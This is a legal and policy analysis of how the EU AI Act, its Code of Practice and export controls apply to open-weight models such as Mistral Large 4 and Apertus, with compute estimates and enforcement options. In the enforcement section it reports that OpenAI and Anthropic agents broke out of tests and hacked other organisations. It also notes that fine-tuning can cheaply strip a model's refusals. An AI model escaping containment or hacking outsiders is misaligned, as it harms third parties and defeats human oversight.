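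The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to its prohibitions, which cover anyone who puts a forbidden AI system on the EU market or uses one. A website that undresses people in photos is clearly illegal, even if its owner built it on a legal open model. The model developer's legal position is less certain. A file of weights is arguably not a "system" until someone adds the software to run it, but Black Forest Labs also publishes such software and offers its models on its own servers. If a regulator asked whether the company had done enough to prevent abuse, the Cinder results would be its best defence, and a developer with no safeguards would be at much greater legal risk.

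The ban will be hardest to enforce against people who run a modified model at home, because nobody else sees what they make. It also doesn't cover the ordinary use of cloned voices for fraud, which other laws already forbid.

### Routes to the frontier

Money is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. At 35 percent of full speed, a chip like those Mistral used does about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a model at 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32 million chip-hours. Assuming $4 an hour, that would cost about $130 million, and Black Forest Labs has raised more than three times as much. But this estimate excludes staff, data and failed experiments, and the Apertus results show that a small team can use its compute and still get a mediocre model.

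Black Forest Labs is the most likely to need training runs of that size, because its plans go beyond pictures. It has worked with mimic robotics on a version of FLUX 3 that predicts a robot's actions, and the two companies are testing it on production tasks at Audi. A model that can act in the physical world would be much closer to the general systems that governments worry about. It would also be far more valuable, so the company might well keep the weights private.

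It is cheaper to start from someone else's model. Kyutai made Voice of Reason, a pair of open-weight models that solve spoken mathematics problems, by further training a Chinese speech model, GLM-4-Voice-9B. The share of correct answers rose from 27 to 77 percent, and the reinforcement learning took only 16 chips, according to Le Fil IA's *Kyutai lance Voice of Reason, un modèle vocal natif* (2026). A European company could do the same with a much stronger Chinese model and publish the result. A US–China limit would gradually remove this option, because the newest base models would no longer be public, although models published before the limit would remain available.

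## What does the EU AI Act require of open models?

The AI Act allows developers to publish the weights of general-purpose models, and it exempts those who use a free licence from some paperwork. They must still respect copyright and summarise their training data. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the exemption normally ends and the developer must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Training Apertus took about three quarters of that amount. Mistral's Large 4 probably took more than the full amount, and its licence would not qualify for the exemption anyway.

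The rules are in Chapter V of the Act, Regulation 2024/1689. The European Commission explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, seems to have left these rules unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the main changes. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, finds that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force, and the duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

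### Which models and developers the rules cover

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many products. Nobody can list all those tasks, so the Commission uses a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose 10²³ because training a billion-parameter model on a lot of data takes roughly that much compute.

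The test can wrongly include or exclude a model. A model that only transcribes speech, reads text aloud, enlarges images or composes music is not general-purpose because it does one task, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Kyutai's Pocket TTS and Stability AI's music model should therefore fall outside the rules. Moshi is borderline, since training its language model took about 9 × 10²² FLOP and the audio training added more. The FLUX image models are probably covered. One of the Commission's examples of a general-purpose model is an image model with a billion parameters trained with 10²³ FLOP, and FLUX.2 dev has 32 billion.

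The duties fall on the provider, normally the developer that puts the model on the EU market under its own name. Posting the weights on a site such as Hugging Face counts as putting the model on the market, and the provider is the developer that posted them, not the site. For a consortium such as OpenEuroLLM, the provider is usually the coordinator. Developers outside the EU have the same duties if they supply the EU market.

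The Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free. It is unclear whether that includes Apertus, which two Swiss universities give away. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal study critical of the rules, lists non-commercial models as a possible loophole. The loophole is probably small for Apertus, because Proton has built it into its assistant Lumo, which Europeans can use. If a company builds a model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats the model as being on the EU market too, and its developer as the provider unless the developer has clearly excluded the EU.

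### What every provider owes

Article 53(1) contains four duties:

- to write technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- to give companies that build on the model the information they need about it
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training data, using the AI Office's template.

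The copyright policy has to respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. One way to do this is to use robots.txt files, as the Apertus team does.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, under Article 54. Providers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. This extension covers Mistral's Large 2 but not Apertus, which came out a month after the cutoff.

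### What an open release is excused from

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt free and open-source models from the first two duties and from having to appoint a representative. The reasoning is that outsiders can already see how the model is built and used. But published weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer handled copyright, so the other two duties remain. A developer like Kyutai, which publishes weights but not recordings, would still have to summarise its training data if its model is general-purpose.

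The weights, a description of the architecture and instructions for use must all be public. The licence must also let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without payment. The European Commission gives four examples of terms that fail: restrictions to research or non-commercial use, bans on redistribution, extra conditions for products with many users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses.

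Many European releases that people call open source would fail this test:

| Model | Main licence terms | Would the licence qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Mistral Large 3, FLUX.2 klein 4B | Apache 2.0, almost any use | Yes |
| Moshi | CC BY 4.0, users must credit Kyutai | Yes |
| FLUX.2 dev, FLUX.2 klein 9B | Non-commercial use only | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | Research use, separate agreement for business | No |
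| Mistral Medium 3.5 | No rights for companies with revenue above $20 million a month | Almost certainly not |
| Mistral Large 4 | Separate licence for companies that sell access to models | Almost certainly not |

Under Large 4's licence, a company that sells access to hosted models, or has an affiliate that does, needs Mistral's permission for any commercial use of the model, not just hosting (Cornelißen, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026). This closely matches the Commission's fourth example. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 would probably fail as well, because they require hosting companies to make a separate agreement once their group's revenue passes $20 million.

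A licence may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. Developers may also verify users' identities for safety reasons. But the Commission treats a demand for personal data as a kind of payment, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from them.

On a strict reading, Apertus could lose its exemption even though its licence qualifies, because its download page now asks for an email address. The team wants the addresses so that it can announce new weights after deletion requests, which is a public-spirited reason but not obviously a security one. The team already publishes most of the documentation it would then have to provide, so the main new burden would be appointing a representative in the EU.

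### Systemic risk

The exemption doesn't apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That total includes compute used for anything that makes the model more capable, including fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data.

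The process has several steps:

1. **Estimate.** Before the main training run starts, the developer works out how much compute the model will need. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent.
2. **Notification.** If the total will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. That can be months before the model exists. A developer that expected to stay below must keep track and notify if its plans change.
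3. **Rebuttal.** With the notification, the developer may argue that the model is an exception. It has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast test results. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model that needs safeguards still has the risk.
4. **Decision.** The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If it agrees, they end. If the facts later change substantially, the developer has to notify it again.

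The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under Annex XIII as adopted in 2024, it must consider the model's size, training data, compute, input and output types, test results and reach, and must presume a wide reach once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. People can download and copy open-weight models without an account, so these models often have no registered users, and the Commission would probably have to rely on the other criteria. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

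Article 55 then adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

The provider of a model with systemic risk must also provide the documentation that open releases are otherwise exempt from. None of these obligations forbids publishing the model's weights.

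### Calculating the compute of Large 4 and Apertus

The guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. The first is the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, which they give for dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model such as Large 4, only the active parameters should count. With its full 1.05 trillion parameters, Large 4 would seem to reach 10²⁵ FLOP after just 1.6 trillion tokens. With the 49 billion active ones, the threshold is

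10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 49 × 10⁹) ≈ 34 trillion tokens.

With 52 billion, the higher figure in some reports, it would be 32 trillion. Mistral has not published its token count.

For Apertus 70B, the same calculation gives 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 24 trillion tokens, and the Swiss team has used 17 trillion so far:

| | Apertus 70B, version 1.5 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 70 billion | 49 billion |
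| FLOP per training token | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 24 trillion | 34 trillion |
| Tokens used | 17 trillion | not published |
| Estimated training compute | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 to 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Share of the threshold | 76% | 150 to 200% |

Apertus 70B would remain just below the threshold even if its true total were 30 percent higher, at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But further training by the developer counts toward the same model's total, so the team could add only about 6 trillion more tokens before Apertus 70B crossed the threshold. If the team trains version 2.0 from scratch, the count starts again. Apertus 8B has used about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold.

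The estimate for Large 4 uses the second method, which is based on the hardware and the training time. Mistral's 3,800 chips could have done about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two months at full speed. Training would have used less than 10²⁵ FLOP only if the chips averaged less than about 20 percent of full speed, which would be poor for a large run. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives the number of chips as 4,000, which hardly changes the result.

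Under the guidelines, the three weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the released version also count toward the total. They would add about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Mistral used the whole cluster at 30 percent of full speed. The guidelines also count every operation equally, regardless of its precision. Blackwell chips run about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at the 16-bit precision assumed here, so the total would be higher if Mistral did part of the training at 8-bit precision.

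Large 4 is therefore very likely above the threshold, though only Mistral has the records to settle the question.

### Has Mistral notified the Commission?

Neither Mistral nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether Mistral notified the Commission about Large 4. Such notifications need not be announced, so the lack of a public statement is little evidence either way. If Mistral planned to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP for training, it had to notify the Commission well before the preview opened on 6 October, probably before training began.

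Mistral could try to rebut the presumption. The Commission says that the bar for "high-impact" rises as the most advanced models improve, and Large 4 is about ten months behind the best closed models. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. Large 4 is at twice the threshold, which is small compared with the 50 times that frontier models had reached by 2025.

Mistral's marketing would make that argument harder. When it announced the preview, Mistral wrote that Large 4 ranked among the world's top five models on an independent cybersecurity index. It also claimed that the model beat frontier closed models at visual grounding, the ability to locate things in an image. The Commission could reasonably ask why a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws has no high-impact capabilities. A successful rebuttal would free Mistral from the duties of Article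 55, but it would still have to provide all the ordinary documentation because of its licence.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Aleph Alpha and Pleias are on the European Commission's main list of signatories, which means that they accepted all three. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Kyutai, the Swiss institutions behind Apertus and the leading Chinese developers are not on the main list.

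A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties as signatories, but it must find another way to show that it meets them. The Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission will mostly check whether they keep to the Code.

### The Code on models with public weights

The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It asks signatories to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model against that standard and release it only if it passes. They must always consider the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. They also send the AI Office a report on the model and its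 risks.

The chapter has no separate regime for open-weight models, but its requirements are harder to meet for a developer that plans to publish its weights. The developer's safeguards should withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, and it has to consider how it will release the model. One suggested precaution is to withhold the weights at first and give access in stages. Mistral did something like this when it offered Large 4 only through its own servers for three weeks. But its published refusal rate doesn't cover fine-tuning, so it alone would not show that the safeguards are robust enough. Mistral may have given the AI Office better evidence in private.

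The chapter's security rules require signatories to guard a model against theft and unauthorised release, but only until they publish its weights, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Developers don't have to secure a model's weights if another model with public weights is more capable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 both score 32 on the general index, six points more than Mistral's Large 4, so Mistral might have claimed this exemption before the release, though it would be harder to claim for coding. A US–China release limit could gradually make the exemption rarer. If no stronger Chinese models appeared, the best European developer would eventually have no more capable public model to cite, and it would have to secure its weights until it published them.

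The Code already contains a kind of release limit, since signatories promise not to release a model whose risks they consider unacceptable. Unlike a limit that Washington and Beijing might agree on, this one lets each developer decide which risks are unacceptable and assess its own model, subject to review by the AI Office. A developer could conclude that a model is safe enough to sell through its servers, where it can monitor use, but too dangerous to publish its weights. Mistral might therefore withhold the weights of a future model even if no new law required it.

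### When modifying a model makes someone a provider

Thousands of people fine-tune open-weight models, and the Commission doesn't want to regulate them all. As a rule, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Large 4, that threshold is 5 to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or at least two thirds of the total compute used for Apertus 70B. For Apertus 70B, the threshold is 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough to train it on about 6 trillion tokens.

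If the modifier cannot find or estimate the original figure, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other.

A modifier who passes the limit has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to have it too, and its new provider must notify the Commission and take on the duties of Article 55.

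The Commission acknowledges that almost no one will reach these limits at present, but it expects the rule to matter more as people use more compute to modify models. Kyutai used just 16 chips for the reinforcement learning in Voice of Reason, its adaptation of a Chinese speech model. A European company that fine-tuned a powerful Chinese model and published the result would normally have no provider duties for it either, and the Chinese developer would remain the only provider.

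The rule is least convincing for safety, because a small modification can be a dangerous one. Suppose that someone fine-tunes Large 4 on 10 million tokens to stop it refusing requests. That takes

6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

more than a million times less than the limit. The legal study mentioned earlier also lists fine-tuning among the ways to avoid the Act's duties. The Commission's answer would presumably be that compute is only an indicator. What formally matters is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing the safeguards from a strong model could well do that.

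The guidelines also justify the limit on the grounds that the original provider can't foresee the effects of a very large modification. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Mistral would then have to account for users removing safeguards in its own risk assessment. That is sensible, because the AI Office can find Mistral far more easily than it can find an anonymous user.

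### Is compute the right measure?

The most common criticism of the 10²⁵ threshold is that it is out of date, because lawmakers based it on the models of 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be covered, because the Act's definition refers to the most advanced models.

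France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has no similar interest in the matter and worries a great deal about AI's dangers, also supports a revision. The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. It made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but as of April it had not committed to a change. A new threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would free Large 4 from the presumption.

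Some capable models need little compute, and a higher threshold would still not cover them. Distillation, for example, trains a small model to imitate a large one. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the large model doesn't count toward the small model's total, so a developer could produce a strong model while staying below 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy", but defends using it because developers can estimate it easily and before training starts. The threshold creates only a presumption, so the Commission can excuse a weak model above it or designate a dangerous one below it.

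This defence is fairly strong for a rule meant to pick out models for closer scrutiny. But the remedies take much longer than uploading a model. If the Commission designates an open-weight model after its release, the provider's new duties can't affect the copies people have already downloaded.

### Can a developer meet these duties after publication?

The Act expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including after release. This is difficult for every open-weight model in that category because developers have little control over weights once they are public. For example, the better safeguards that Mistral plans for Large 4 won't automatically reach people who run their own copies.

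The Act does not appear to ban open-weight models with systemic risk, even though some of its duties, read literally, are impossible to meet in full. Article 53(2) expressly covers models that have both a free licence and systemic risk, and it only removes their exemption. The Act also requires appropriate measures, which need not mean complete control.

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still follow reports of misuse, test the modified versions that people share, publish corrected weights and tell the AI Office about serious incidents. It also keeps full control over the copy on its own servers. But it has to do most of the work before publication, while it can still decide not to release the model. It should test the model with the safeguards removed and ask whether the risk would be acceptable in that state.

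The law therefore relies almost entirely on the developer's own decision to publish the weights, which can't be reversed. This was probably tolerable for Large 4 because slightly stronger Chinese models were already public. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a developer that published the most capable open-weight model in the world.

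## Can the EU block an open release or adopt an outside limit?

The European Commission could probably stop a developer from publishing a model's weights in the EU, but only if it acted before the upload and had reason to believe that the developer had broken the AI Act. There is no public sign that it has tried. After publication, it can fine the developer and tell it to take the files down, but copies will stay in circulation. The EU also has no ready-made way to adopt a limit that other countries have agreed on. It could use its existing powers against individual models above the limit, but a general ban would need a new law. Switzerland and the United Kingdom would have to act separately.

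### Acting before the upload

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. But in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if those discussions fall short.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to demand, under Article 91, a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance by a set deadline. It should often know about a large model months before release, because developers must notify it if they expect to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. People who work with a developer can also report violations through a whistleblower tool, which the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

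If the documents don't settle the question, Article 92 allows the AI Office to run its own tests on the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for the weights and any access the developer's own staff have, and it can make the developer switch off logging so that nobody sees which tests the Commission runs. For an open-weight model, this power matters most before release, because afterwards the Commission can download the model. It may still want unpublished versions, such as one without safeguards.

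Article 93 then lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request. A developer may also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Mistral could, for instance, promise to keep a model on its own servers until it had fixed a weakness.

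The July regulation contains the EU's quickest power to block a release. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". To do so, it needs at least a preliminary finding that the developer has infringed the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

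That last condition limits the power considerably. Publishing weights is legal, so the Commission would have to find some other fault, such as a risk assessment that ignored hostile fine-tuning. A developer that had done its assessments properly could publish a very capable model without giving the Commission grounds to use this power.

A court might also reject the interim power. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention it. The Commission created it in an implementing regulation, based on clauses of the Act that let it set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A developer could argue that a power to stop a release goes beyond detailed rules and that only the EU's legislators could grant it. Under Recital 169 of the Act, the Court of Justice can review all of the Commission's decisions.

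Timing also makes it harder to block a release, because the Act's definitions in Article 3 exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But a model is on the market as soon as customers in the EU can use it, even if the weights are still private. Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 for 23 days before it published the weights, and the Commission could have used all of its powers during that time.

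Even that would have left little time. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety checks, including at least ten working days to respond before a decision, except in urgent cases. The Commission could have fitted a hearing into the 23 days, but probably not a thorough evaluation too. If a developer uploads a new model without any preview, the model first reaches the market when it is published, which is too late to block the release.

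### Recall after publication

The Act defines a recall only for AI systems, not for models. Recalling a system means any measure "aiming to" get it back from its users, take it out of service or disable it. If the same definition applies to models, Mistral could comply by deleting the model's files from Hugging Face, ending access on its own servers and telling customers to stop using their copies. Because the definition depends on a measure's aim, Mistral might fulfil its duty even if thousands of copies kept running.

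Users who follow the terms of Apache 2.0, the licence of Apertus and Mistral's Large 3, would also keep their copyright permission, because the licence is irrevocable. A request under Article 93 goes to the provider, so it doesn't oblige Hugging Face or a private user to delete anything. National authorities can order hosting services to act against illegal content under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, but whether a recalled model counts as illegal content is untested.

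A recall could still have some effect, though least on the people most likely to misuse the weights. Companies with legal departments would mostly stop using the model, and European cloud services would probably stop offering it.

Fines can deter an open release but cannot block it. Article 101 caps them at 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the cap is €15 million, which is half a percent of what Mistral raised in September 2026. The Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

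### Enforcement so far

The Commission first used its powers in late August, a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, mainly those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

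Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients of the requests. In October she told the scientific panel that the requests had gone to providers around the world, and that one topic was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office asked for more information, including the number of incidents, which ones affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings may open in December 2026 or January 2027. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission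 spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

There appears to be no public record of action against a named open-weight model, European or Chinese. The EU may still have contacted open-weight developers. Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it had received a request, and the copyright letters may well have gone to Chinese companies. No one has reported an evaluation or restriction of any model, open or closed.

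The AI Office may also lack the staff for several difficult cases at once. Before the powers took effect, about 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several researchers ask EU leaders to support using every available power, up to removing models from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute. The EU would need the same ability to apply a limit based on training compute.

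### The dispute over research

Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treats the inquiries as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a laboratory. If the Act does not apply during testing, the Commission may also have no authority over a dangerous open-weight model until its developer uploads it.

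Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system is "placed on the market or put into service". Article 2(6) exempts models and systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues that both exemptions are narrower than they look. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A company that uses an unreleased model in its daily work may therefore already have duties under the Act. Pistillo adds that the scientific exemption doesn't cover research aimed at a product, which describes most of what AI companies do.

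One good objection is that Recital 97 also says the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided that these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Another is that recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding. Pistillo treats the matter as open, so *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) states with more certainty than the law supports that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

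If Pistillo is right, the Commission has more authority over Mistral than over OpenAI. Engineers in Paris who write code with an unreleased model are using it in the EU, whereas a test in California is not obviously a use in the EU. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, Mistral has also promised to assess risks throughout development. The Commission could more easily hold Mistral to that promise than prove that the Act covers a laboratory experiment.

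Universities can't rely on the AI Act's research exemption once they publish a model. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who post models on sites such as Hugging Face alongside their papers may come under the Act. A public release is hard to describe as solely for research, because anyone can use the model for anything.

### Ways to adopt an outside limit

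Suppose the United States and China agreed not to publish models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU wanted to follow. The table lists the EU's options, with estimated times that assume broad political support.

| Route | Who decides | Likely time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the AI Act's compute threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 6 to 12 months | Adds or removes duties but cannot forbid publication |
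| Designate and restrict single models | Commission | Weeks to months for each model | Needs evidence about each model |
| Revise the Code of Practice | AI Office, with developers and experts | About 9 months | Voluntary |
| Add weights to the EU's dual-use export list | Commission, following international commitments | A year or more | Exemption for technology in the public domain |
| National export control | One member state | Weeks to months | Same exemption, and covers only that country's exporters |
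| New EU law | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | 8 months to 3 years | Agreement among governments, fundamental rights |
| Treaty | Council, usually with Parliament's consent | Several years | Division of powers between the EU and its members |

Changing the threshold would achieve little, because every model above 10²⁶ FLOP is already above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ and has the extra duties. The Commission would make the change by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, objects within three months. They can extend that period by another three. A delegated act would be more useful if the outside limit depended on tests of dangerous skills, because the Commission can also add benchmarks to the criteria for systemic risk.

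If a model failed such tests despite having used little compute, the Commission could designate it, evaluate it and then ask the developer not to publish the weights. It might also announce that it would treat every model above the US–China line with suspicion. But it would have to justify each restriction with evidence of risk in the EU. The US–China agreement would not count as such evidence, though the two governments' test results might if they shared them.

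Revising the Code of Practice is legally the simplest route. Signatories could promise not to release the weights of models above an agreed threshold. Drafting the first Code took a little over nine months, from September 2024 to July 2025, and adding a single commitment should take less time. But developers can refuse to sign or can withdraw, and a company whose business depended on publishing the strongest open model would have good reason to do so.

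### Export controls on weights

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, requires a licence to export listed goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It covers electronic transfers, including making software available online to people outside the EU. Uploading weights to a public website would therefore be an export if weights were on the list.

The Commission can add model weights to the EU's main export control list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in international export control arrangements or treaties. The most relevant arrangement is Wassenaar, whose 42 members include the United States, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and nearly all EU countries, but not China. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia could block an entry for model weights. The Commission got around this problem in 2025 when it added controls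 on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment that Wassenaar had not formally adopted, on the grounds that member states had committed to them. A pact between only the United States and China would not create such a commitment.

The public-domain exemption is harder to overcome. The controls don't apply to software or technology that is already available without restrictions on its further spread. Open weights fit that description as soon as they are online. It is difficult to say whether the exemption also protects the upload that first makes them public.

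A Dutch court has considered this question in virology. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing a paper on how the H5N1 bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier obtained the licence and published the paper, but contested the need for a licence. In 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government, finding that neither the public-domain exemption nor the basic-research exemption applied. An appeal court set the ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, so the point remains unsettled. The case suggests that a European government could at least try to require a licence for the first publication of model weights, and shows how contentious that would be.

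Member states can act faster alone than through the EU. Article 9 of the dual-use regulation lets them control unlisted items for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands has done with chipmaking equipment. France signed an order on quantum computers and chip technology on 2 February 2024, and it took effect on 1 March. A similar French order on model weights would cover Mistral, the European developer nearest to the frontier, and would be the fastest way to block its open releases. It would not cover a developer in another member state, such as Germany, unless that state chose to apply the French list to its own exporters.

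A national ban outside export law would be harder to defend legally than one under it. The AI Act sets common rules so that member states don't each impose their own restrictions on AI. A government could argue that national security is its sole responsibility under the EU treaties. But the Court of Justice held in 2020, in a case about communications data, that invoking national security does not by itself free a state from EU law. The French government would have to show that the threat was genuine and that a ban was proportionate.

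### A new law or a treaty

The most dependable way to forbid publication above a certain level would be to amend the AI Act. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, but the Digital Omnibus took eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026. An amendment needs a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, meaning at least 55 percent of member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A blocking minority normally takes at least four states, so France would need at least three allies with large enough populations to block an amendment.

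Such a law would also have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom of expression, scientific research and business. A narrow ban on models that had failed serious safety tests would have a fair chance of surviving in court. A ban based only on compute would be easier to challenge, because some of the models it covered might be harmless.

A treaty would take longest. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission usually recommends negotiations, and the Council authorises them and then decides whether to sign and conclude the result. Parliament would also have to consent, because the treaty would cover matters on which it legislates. The EU already has common rules for general-purpose models, which gives it a strong claim to negotiate alone. But if the treaty also touched on national security, member states would probably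 insist on joining in their own right. Each would then have to ratify it, which can take years. Some member states had still not ratified the EU's trade agreement with Canada nine years after it was signed in 2016.

A non-binding pledge would be quicker, but the Commission could not make one on its own. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission needs the Council's approval even to sign a non-binding text with another country on the EU's behalf. If the US and China exchanged parallel pledges and invited the EU to make a third, national governments would have to agree first.

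### Switzerland and the United Kingdom

None of these EU measures would apply in Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The Commission could ask EPFL and ETH Zurich to withdraw a future Apertus model from the EU market, but could not stop them from publishing it in Switzerland.

The United Kingdom signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI, in September 2024, and Switzerland signed it in March 2025. Neither had ratified it by the end of 2025. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The convention requires its parties to manage the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. It does not limit the publication of weights. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, and lets countries exempt activities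 that protect national security. Ratifying it would give neither government a new reason to block a model like Apertus.

Switzerland has no general AI law. In February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the convention and change existing laws where necessary instead of copying the AI Act. It asked for a draft by the end of 2026. The draft will then go through public consultation, parliament and possibly a referendum, so new rules are unlikely before 2028. Swiss export controls mostly follow arrangements such as Wassenaar. The constitution also lets the Federal Council issue temporary orders to protect the country's security, but only against a serious threat that already exists or is imminent.

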